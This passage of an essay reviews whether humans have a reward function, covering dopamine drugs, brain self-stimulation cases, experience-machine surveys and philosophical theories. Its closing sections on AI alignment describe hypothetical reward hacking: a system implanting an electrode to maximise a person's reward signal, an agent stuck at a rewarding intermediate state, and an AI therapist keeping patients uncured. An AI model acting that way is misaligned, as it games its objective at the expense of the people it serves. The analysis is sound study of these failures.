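It is tempting to say that an agonist adds reward to gambling, but other explanations fit as well. One concerns learning from losses. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2004 that Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, and that patients off medication did the opposite. Suppose that a £1 bet has an even chance of winning 80p or losing the pound. On average it loses 10p. If the drug halves the effect of every negative prediction error, the learner's estimate, V, settles where

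0.5 × (0.8 − V) = 0.5 × 0.5 × (V + 1),

which gives V = 0.2. The gambler now expects to gain 20p from a bet that loses 10p, although the reward for each win and loss is the same as before.

The drug might instead make the casino more attractive without changing what the person has learned, as in Berridge and Robinson's account of wanting. Or it might weaken self-control. *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* cites research that links compulsive sexual behaviour to disrupted inhibition by the frontal part of the brain. All three possibilities are changes to the learner or its choices, so a modeller who explained the gambling by adding a reward for it would put the change in the wrong part of the model.

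Taking the tablet is an action on the internal environment, but the drug then acts on the agent directly, much as wine does. A patient who calls the urge intrusive is describing how it feels, so we still don't know which of these processes the drug has altered. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs and for prolactinoma, a tumour of the pituitary gland, and trials in these illnesses would at least help to separate the drug's effects from those of Parkinson's disease.

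### People who could stimulate their own brains

An electrode affects a smaller region of the brain than a tablet does, and the person can switch it on and off. Rats will work for electrical brain stimulation until they collapse, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains, and they could explain what they were doing.

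*When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment published in 1963 by a group under the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University. The subject was a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave him a lever and a button that each activated one electrode. He operated the controls, but the researchers varied the current and which electrodes the controls activated. The paper considers this a clear example of mind control.

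Pressing a button doesn't show that the person likes the result. Heath described another patient, a man with epilepsy, who could choose between several buttons. The one he pressed most stimulated part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and it made him irritable. He explained that it brought him close to recalling a memory and that he kept pressing to try to recall it fully. An observer who inferred his reward function from how often he pressed each button would have wrongly concluded that this site was the most pleasant.

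In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported the case of a woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. The stimulation produced erotic sensations, and at times she used it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, treating the urge to use it as an outside influence to guard against, but then acted on the urge and demanded it back. A single reward function could fit both requests if the state included whether the device was within reach, but then she would seem to have two sets of preferences, and we could not tell from the model which was hers.

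Other patients' accounts are less dramatic. Heath reported in 1964 that stimulating the septal region caused varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* mentions a disagreement about whether such stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews the use of septal stimulation to treat pain. In a 1967 series of six patients, only one had satisfactory relief, while the others said they felt comfortable but could still perceive the pain. In another series, 12 of 19 patients had partial relief, and stronger currents brought well-being and relaxation. Septal stimulation could also cause flushing, tingling and nausea.

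The comfortable patients apparently still felt the sensation but didn't find it unpleasant, as we would expect if the brain computes reward separately from what it senses. However, people in severe pain who have just had brain surgery have strong reasons to hope for relief and to tell the surgeon that it has worked. As with Olds and Milner's rats, we also can't tell from electrical stimulation which chemical was responsible.

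This evidence is weak, and it is also hard to improve. Doctors publish cases because they are unusual, so we can't infer from one woman with a sore finger how many people with similar implants used them sensibly. Heath's patients were often seriously ill, and it is doubtful how freely they could refuse. In a case they published in 1972, Heath and a colleague used septal stimulation to try to change a gay man's sexual orientation. Researchers with such aims were poor judges of what their patients wanted, and nobody should repeat the experiments to check.

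### Choosing the experience machine

Researchers can also survey healthy people about similar choices. Most of these surveys use a thought experiment from *The Experience Machine*, in which the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they desired. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, while it seemed to them that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether people should plug in for life, and thought that most would refuse because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

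In surveys, most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. Among 1,642 philosophers in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would.

They often gave reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of the students who refused had rejected some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities, although Nozick had specified that everyone else could plug in too. These people may not have objected to a life of artificial pleasure as such.

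Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the question. He told undergraduates that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, so the 13% is three people.

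De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. This doesn't mean that they place no value on reality. Let g be the extra pleasure in the machine, w the value of living in reality, and c the cost of giving up one's present life. Then

- someone in reality enters the machine if g − w − c > 0;
- someone in the machine leaves it if w − g − c > 0.

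If g = 3, w = 4 and c = 2, the person keeps their current life in both cases, even though reality matters more to them than the extra pleasure. A reward function can represent this as long as the state records which life the person has been living.

Part of c may be other people. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) found that 42% of 140 Americans would accept a place in an experience machine. In a second version, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so participants would lose contact with them whether or not they accepted, and 68% of 101 accepted. The machine supplied improved copies of these people in both versions. Much of what people valued about reality seems to have been the company of particular people.

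Weijers had earlier tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger named Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine. About 55% thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. But nearly all of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) made Boris's two possible lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

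Rowland's result shows only that w is above zero, since even a slight preference for reality would decide the choice when the pleasure is equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. That largely answers the objection, although someone who doubted that reality mattered could still sensibly choose it, because Boris lost nothing by it.

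### From the machine to a pill

The experience machine changes everything a person perceives. A pill could change only how the person feels about the world, which makes it a closer match to an altered reward signal. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. People may mind losing touch with the world more than they mind an unearned good feeling. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank, which could explain part of the difference.

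Other surveys found less enthusiasm for pills. The World Database of Happiness' *Study BBC (2006)* records a 2005 telephone survey of 1,001 people in the UK, in which the interviewer described a legal drug that made people happy and had no side effects. Only 262 said they would take it on some occasions, and 721 said they would not. Taking the drug occasionally was a smaller commitment than living in a machine, yet a smaller share of people accepted than in Hindriks and Douven's study. In a YouGov survey, 64% would take a pill to become smarter, so people weren't simply against pills, but only 26% would try recreational drugs if these had no harmful side effects.

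One explanation is that people treat feeling happy as evidence that their lives are going well, and see little point in producing the feeling alone. Someone who is pleased with a friendship wants the friend as well as the pleasure. But a person might also refuse because they doubt that any drug is free of side effects, or because they think taking drugs is shameful. The telephone survey doesn't show which reasons people had, since it recorded only how firmly they said yes or no.

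The questions also differed, since the PhilPapers survey asked philosophers whether they would enter the machine, while Weijers asked what would be best. What someone would do can differ from what would be best, and PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* raises the possibility that the survey should have asked what was rational. Even an honest answer about what someone would do is only a prediction. Before treatment, most Parkinson's patients would presumably have refused a pill that made them gamble away their savings, yet some of them gambled once they were taking one.

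## Philosophical arguments: what, if anything, the human reward function is

An agent that tried only to maximise its reward signal would take a happiness pill or enter an experience machine if doing so raised the signal enough. Most people say they would refuse. Perhaps people aren't reinforcement learners, or perhaps they are but aren't trying to maximise the signal in their brains.

If people are reinforcement learners of the standard kind, reward has two jobs. It teaches, because each reward signal enters the prediction error and so changes the learner's estimates. It also defines success, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Patrick Butlin distinguishes these roles in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that they place conflicting requirements on what could count as reward in a person.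 A teaching signal has to be simple enough for a brain to produce from birth, but success ought to be something people care about for its own sake. A chess program doesn't have this conflict, because a reward of 1 for winning can serve both purposes.

### Innate rewards

According to nativism, human reward consists of the signals innately triggered by certain stimuli, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else has value because it predicts these primary rewards, as a $20 note predicts a meal. Nativism fits reward's role as a teaching signal well, because a learner's estimates can only settle if the same stimuli keep producing the same signals. Byrnes takes this view of the brain's reward function in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

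De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes science, love and greatness mere means to more innate signals. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the theory that people pursue only their own pleasure.

A nativist can reply that innate rewards include more than food and sex. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the brain's built-in teaching signals as much more diverse and elaborate than the reward functions of today's AI. If curiosity and companionship are also innately rewarding, a scientist need not be working for food. But people also care about a particular theorem or a particular child, and evolution can't have made those specific things innate rewards.

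The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, suggests how something could become rewarding. Someone grows up watching the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with their father and friends. Camaraderie and displays of athleticism are innately rewarding, and through attachment the team becomes a source of reward signals too. If this is more than ordinary secondary reward, the fan should still care about the team long after they stop watching it with their father. The innate part would then be a rule for forming attachments, and a modeller would have to include the fan's past in the state.

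De Font-Reaulx's other objection is that if reward is the signal itself, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it, which is known as wireheading. But people regard this sort of behaviour as a disorder and can often resist it when they reflect. His everyday example is compulsively scrolling through bad news.

How serious this objection is depends on what "maximising reward" means. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, warn that a capable agent might short-circuit its reward signal, but they also model agents that evaluate outcomes with a reward function instead of adding up incoming signals. Suppose that drinking when thirsty is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and pressing a button sends the agent a signal of 100 but provides no water. An agent that adds up signals presses the button, while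 an agent that scores each future with its present reward function gives the button 0 and drinks instead.

Balleine's sated rats seemed to have to eat food to learn that they no longer wanted it. This counts against a nativist who says that people are like the agent at the tap, because such an agent has to know its own reward function.

### Goals that people acquire

Juechems and Summerfield avoid these objections by making reward depend on goals, including ones that people acquire during their lives. They give the example of a high-school student choosing a career. Working out which of all her possible futures would bring the most reward would take an impossibly large calculation. Instead she decides to become a lawyer, and then studying for exams is rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. Most people would explain her behaviour the same way.

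They support the idea of acquired set points with a study of taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. Drivers trying to maximise their income would do better to work longer on busy days and stop early on slow ones. But the study is weak evidence about what the drivers wanted for its own sake, because a daily target is also a convenient rule for deciding when to stop.

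The main difficulty is explaining where goals come from. If people learn their goals, they need a standard of success to learn from, but the goals were supposed to provide that standard. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their account becomes circular at this point. They suggest that basic needs might give rise to simple goals, which in turn require more complex ones, and that friends and advertising also influence people. They think the process is probably partly arbitrary, and say they do not know how people compute goals.

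If all goals ultimately serve basic needs, we are back to nativism, and the student wants to be a lawyer only as a means of meeting those needs. Social influence doesn't explain enough about which goals people adopt either, because people ignore most of the goals that others suggest.

De Font-Reaulx adds that sophisticated goals make poor teaching signals. A mathematician might want to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a claim about prime numbers that nobody has proved. A reward for the proof would have taught mathematicians nothing so far, whereas food can produce a signal within seconds.

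The regress arises only if people acquire their final goals by aiming at something else, so it would not arise if reward signals created new desires as a side effect of learning.

### Desires that reward leaves behind

The AI researcher Alex Turner describes such a process in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to the reward, such as "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends" or the decision to pick up a slice. Because few of these thoughts were about reward, the person becomes more inclined to seek pizza and friends rather than reward. If they had been thinking about activating their reward circuitry, the brain would have strengthened that thought instead, which Turner sees as one path to wireheading.

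He concludes that learners trained by reward will not usually come to care mainly about reward, and that reward is better understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour than as a measure of how good outcomes are.

One objection is that standard theorems guarantee that certain learners will find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that people don't meet the theorems' conditions. If a drug on the other side of the world would produce an enormous reward, a learner that met those conditions would eventually travel there and take it. But people never try most of the actions available to them, and someone who cares about dogs has a reason to avoid becoming a person who cares only about a drug.

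Another objection is that training selects for learners that obtain a lot of reward. Turner points out that it selects equally for learners that obtain anything that always accompanies reward. If thirsty people receive reward only by drinking, one who wants water and one who wants the reward signal will behave identically until a drug or an electrode produces the signal without the water.

The argument has a large gap when applied to people. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without learning to predict its consequences. People predict consequences, at least for important decisions, so a person could work out that a drug would bring more reward and take it for that reason. Turner also accepts that many people care about reward to some extent. He guesses that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza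 over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes imagines a learner as a planner with desires and a "little demon", representing the learning process, that edits them. If the planner desired an event at 10 points but the reward signal is −5 when it happens, the learning process lowers how much the planner desires whatever it was thinking about at the time. The planner can only desire things that it has concepts for, such as sweets, friends or getting out of debt. The whole system tends towards more reward, but the planner pursues what it desires, which may not include reward.

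Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, a desire for reward and nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. Part of his explanation resembles blocking. A child learns that eating a sweet gives a reward of 1. Years later they learn that certain signals in the brain accompany the sweet, but they already expect the full reward, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and they don't come to desire the signals.

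This explains why knowing about dopamine doesn't make people crave it. Someone who tries a drug that produces far more dopamine than they expected can still come to crave the drug, because the prediction error is large and the drug is its obvious cause.

Byrnes's planner is even smaller than Barto's agent, because the process that changes its desires lies outside it. People seem to identify with such a planner only some of the time. Byrnes, for example, would not mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

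He also expects the desires to be somewhat inconsistent, because the learning process makes local corrections without checking them against one another. A person may want to get up early when they think of the day ahead, but to stay in bed when they think of the pillow. If their choice depends on which thought comes to mind, a reward function defined over outcomes cannot describe their desires, though a separate reward function might still have produced them.

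### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx keeps a single fixed target but distinguishes it from the reward signal. His view, which he calls evidentialism, is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to obtain. He compares reward with vision. Light on the retina helps the brain judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina.

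In the formal model, an unknown parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s') of each step. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation, o, whose probability depends on θ, and it updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. If b(θ) is the probability it now gives to θ, its estimate of a state's value is

V(s) = Σ b(θ) × V_θ(s),

an average over everything that basic value might be. The standard model is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value and the agent knows this.

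Suppose that a new drink has a basic value of either 1 or 0, and a person considers these equally likely. A good drink produces a pleasant signal 80% of the time and a worthless one 30% of the time. After one pleasant signal, the probability that the drink is good is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

Now suppose the person learns they had taken a tablet that makes every drink pleasant. The signal was equally likely either way, so the probability returns to 0.5. Evidentialism explains in the same way why people can refuse to wirehead. Pressing the button would only produce evidence they already know is misleading, like an optical illusion they have recognized as one.

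With enough experience, the estimates converge on the true values if the agent's model includes the truth and the evidence is not systematically misleading. A simpler learner that knows nothing of Bayes' rule can also succeed by feeding the signal into the usual prediction error. It is enough that the signal is right on average,

E[o | s, a, s'] = u_θ(s, a, s'),

for the true θ, and that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state under the usual conditions for convergence. If a drink worth 1 produces signals of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the errors cancel out over time.

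Learning fails when the signal is biased. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If each doughnut has a basic value of −1 and produces a signal of +1, the simple learner will settle on a value of +1 however many doughnuts it eats.

This failure also weakens his answer to wireheading. The simple learner treats the button's signal like any other, so it learns to press the button. Only an agent that understands where the signal comes from can discount it. This may correctly describe the woman with the electrode in her thalamus, who asked her family to hide the stimulator and later demanded it back. But it means evidentialism explains resistance only in people who are reflecting.

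De Font-Reaulx argues that reflection can change values directly. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. But this information changes their desire only if they already believe that calories count against basic value. If they learned this from earlier signals, such as feeling ill, the correction is only as reliable as those signals. If they were born with the belief, some of what nativists attribute to the reward function is in the agent's initial beliefs instead.

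A person can check their judgement about the tree by walking up and touching it, but there may be no comparable check on basic value. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* observes that when reward depends on a hidden state, an agent cannot in general learn to do well without further assumptions, even if it can recover from every mistake.

It is also unclear what makes an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and points out that we can explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy. But if no fact determines how holy a pilgrimage is, there is no correct value for Kurt's estimates to converge on, and no signal about holiness can be misleading. Evidentialism can still describe how Kurt thinks, but the convergence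 results do not apply to him.

One difference might show up in behaviour. Commenting online as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx suggests that an agent unsure whether its signals were accurate would hesitate to do anything irreversible. But a person certain of their values and unsure about the world would also hesitate, so an experiment would have to vary the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

### Whether a person has one reward function

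All these positions assume that people learn and choose using something like reward and value. Sripada defends this assumption as valuationism, the view that the mind contains simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour. He bases his case on the many abilities that researchers have modelled with reinforcement learning, including choices about money, other people and morality, as well as movement, attention, self-control and deliberation.

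Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, reaches a similar conclusion, partly from evidence that reward guides where people look and what they attend to. She holds that judging things as better or worse is one of the mind's fundamental activities, but finds too little evidence for the stronger claim that evaluation comes before perception, thought and movement. De Font-Reaulx also accepts valuationism, but his agreement is not entirely independent, since he lists Sripada as chair of his doctoral committee in his CV (de Font-Reaulx, 2025).

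The range of successful models is good evidence that something like value influences many parts of the mind. It is weaker evidence for a single reward function, because researchers usually choose a reward to suit each task. A model of eye movements and a model of charitable giving can both be accurate without sharing a reward.

Researchers also disagree about whether brains represent the values of actions. Some critics prefer policy-gradient models, which adjust the tendency to take each action without first estimating its value. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these models can act without value but still need it to learn.

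Butlin raises a different doubt, that a person may have no unique reward function. It is widely accepted that people have several systems for learning values, such as one for habits and one for planning. If one system learns from sweetness and another from blood sugar, an artificially sweetened drink gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A modeller could add the two rewards together, but the right weights might depend on which system was in control at the time, in which case no single weighting would be correct. Butlin also allows that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice, and then people would have no reward function at all.

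Sripada argues that if a person has a reward function, they cannot change it by learning. An agent that gets more reward from cheese than from grapes may choose grapes by accident, or because it has not yet found the cheese, but it can't choose them knowingly and without error. Nor can it learn to prefer them, because its reward function is the standard by which it judges what it learns. Giving it another reward function for choosing between reward functions doesn't solve this, because that function would then be the fixed standard. Sripada concludes that such an agent would not be morally responsible for what it does.

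Sripada considers an analogy with beliefs. People who start with different beliefs can converge if they see enough evidence, so agents with different reward functions might converge too. He answers that beliefs correspond to value estimates, which change with evidence. He compares the reward function to the measure of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, which evidence does not change.

Sripada's argument is convincing for the model, but less so for people. A drug or an injury may change what a person finds rewarding, which the argument allows because neither is a form of learning. Attachment is harder to classify. Sripada describes the reward function as a fixed basis for forming attachments, so on his account a new love for a football team does not change it. His claim is then compatible with almost any change in what a person cares about, as long as an innate rule produced it.

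### Values in the way people divide up their options

Anyone writing a reward function must first decide what the states are. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that people express some of their values in this decision. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when planning lunch she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?"

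The question can affect what she eats. Suppose that she would enjoy four dishes to the following degrees:

| | Meat | Dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 9 | 6 |
| Mild | 1 | 6 |

If she judges each category by its average, meat scores 5 and dairy scores 6, so she chooses dairy and gets a 6. If she instead asks "spicy or mild?", the averages are 7.5 and 3.5, and she ends up choosing the spicy meat. Her enjoyment of each dish is the same in both cases. Someone who compared all four dishes would choose the spicy meat however they grouped them, and Aronowitz accepts that her argument does not apply to ideal agents. It applies to people because they can't consider every option separately.

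It is less clear that the old division is one of Masha's values. She might see it as a leftover habit and be annoyed to find that it was keeping her from a better lunch. Aronowitz thinks she still values aspects of her former life, but she would behave the same way if she did not.

In either case, adding variables to the state also adds assumptions about the person. A modeller who records whether each dish is spicy assumes that Masha makes this distinction, which she may not. The resulting reward function might describe her tastes perfectly and still wrongly predict what she chooses for lunch.

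### Human reward as something for AI to learn

Butlin takes up the question because of a proposal to make powerful AI systems safe by having them learn what people value and promote it. People value things in several ways, including through their choices, their desires and their reward functions, so designers would have to decide which of these a system should learn. Butlin proposes that a life that scores highly by the chosen standard should be a good life for the person living it.

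He uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning. This disposition covers food, sex, injury and some social interactions, while people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. Reward functions are attractive as a target because they are more fundamental than values that depend on where someone grew up.

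He then asks what a high-reward life would be like. It would have plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real friendships, good relationships. It might also include knowledge and achievement, since some researchers argue that progress in learning is itself rewarding, and other innate rewards might cover achievement. So such a life might contain most of what philosophers list as good for people.

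Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. One is that people may have several reward functions or none. The others concern pleasure and the boundary of the agent.

If pleasure is the reward, any sufficiently pleasant life scores highly, including one in an experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward among several. Butlin regards the relationship between pleasure and reward as unsettled.

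The boundary problem comes from Barto's scheme, in which the agent is a homunculus inside the person. The agent receives reward as an input, so anything that supplies the input supplies the reward. Suppose a person has ten drinks a day when thirsty, and each sends the agent a signal of 1, for a total of 10 a day. An electrode that sent the same signal once a second would produce a total of 86,400 a day. An AI system that had learned to maximise this total would have a reason to implant the electrode, even if the person never drank with friends again.

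If the modeller drew the boundary at the skin and rewarded only events such as drinking, stimulation from the electrode would earn no reward. But that boundary could not account for thirst. The modeller could instead keep Barto's boundary and reward the usual causes of the signal, giving 1 for water entering a dehydrated body and 0 for current from an electrode. But the critic's output trains the learner, and the learner receives the same signal in both cases. To explain why the electrode's signal shouldn't count, the modeller has to appeal to something else, such as de Font-Reaulx's basic value or what the person would want on reflection.

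An experience machine is harder to exclude than an electrode, because it doesn't bypass the critic. It supplies the sights, sounds and tastes that the critic normally responds to, so the critic produces its usual reward. People may need real friends to get much social reward in ordinary life, as Butlin supposes, but they wouldn't in the machine, because a critic that depends on the senses would receive the same input from a perfect imitation of a friend.

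These problems do not show that desires or choices would be a better target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the approach of defining human values as preferences, including versions that describe them as reward or utility. It lists known difficulties, including that preferences change, that some are antisocial, and that they are hard to infer from behaviour.

### Mistaking means for ends

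An AI system would probably have to learn a person's reward function from their choices, and people choose many things for their later effects. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the standard model, vegetables have a high reward in the first case, and a high value but not a high reward in the second. An assistant that confuses the two will keep cooking vegetables for Alice even if she would much rather have a healthier kind of ice cream.

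The confusion can also have much worse results than a disappointing dinner. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states: a waiting state worth 0, a means worth −1 and a goal worth M. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the waiting state has a small probability of reaching the means. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to waiting.

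Take M = 100 and a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, so an agent that always moves on earns

(100 − 1) / 102 = 0.97

per step. Now suppose that an AI system has learned the correct rewards except that it scores the means at 5 instead of −1. By its own measure, completing the cycle earns (100 + 5) / 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. It therefore stays there forever, and the person gets −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

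Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from changes of scale and starting point, the learned reward is

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

In this example, a β of just over 2% is enough to trap the system at the means. Any fixed amount of confusion, however small, provably has this effect once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

A common way of training AI systems can produce the confusion. People compare pairs of short sequences of events, and the system fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that they care only about rewards within the sequences. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the system learns the value function instead of the reward function, given unlimited data. With longer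 sequences, it learns a mixture of the two.

Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the function rewarded being close to success.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. An AI therapist that had learned to treat each short success as an end in itself could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

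The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, but they leave a general theorem for later work. They also think their definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the best reward functions rewarded opening boxes, which was only a means to eating. Human rewards for food, sex and play may have evolved in a similar way. If so, these are means to reproduction that people pursue as ends. An AI system that aimed to help Alice would have to treat them as ends too, but it would have to treat vegetables as a means if she eats them only for her health. It could test whether she does by offering her equally healthy ice cream, though her choice would be informative only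 if she believed the ice cream was that healthy.
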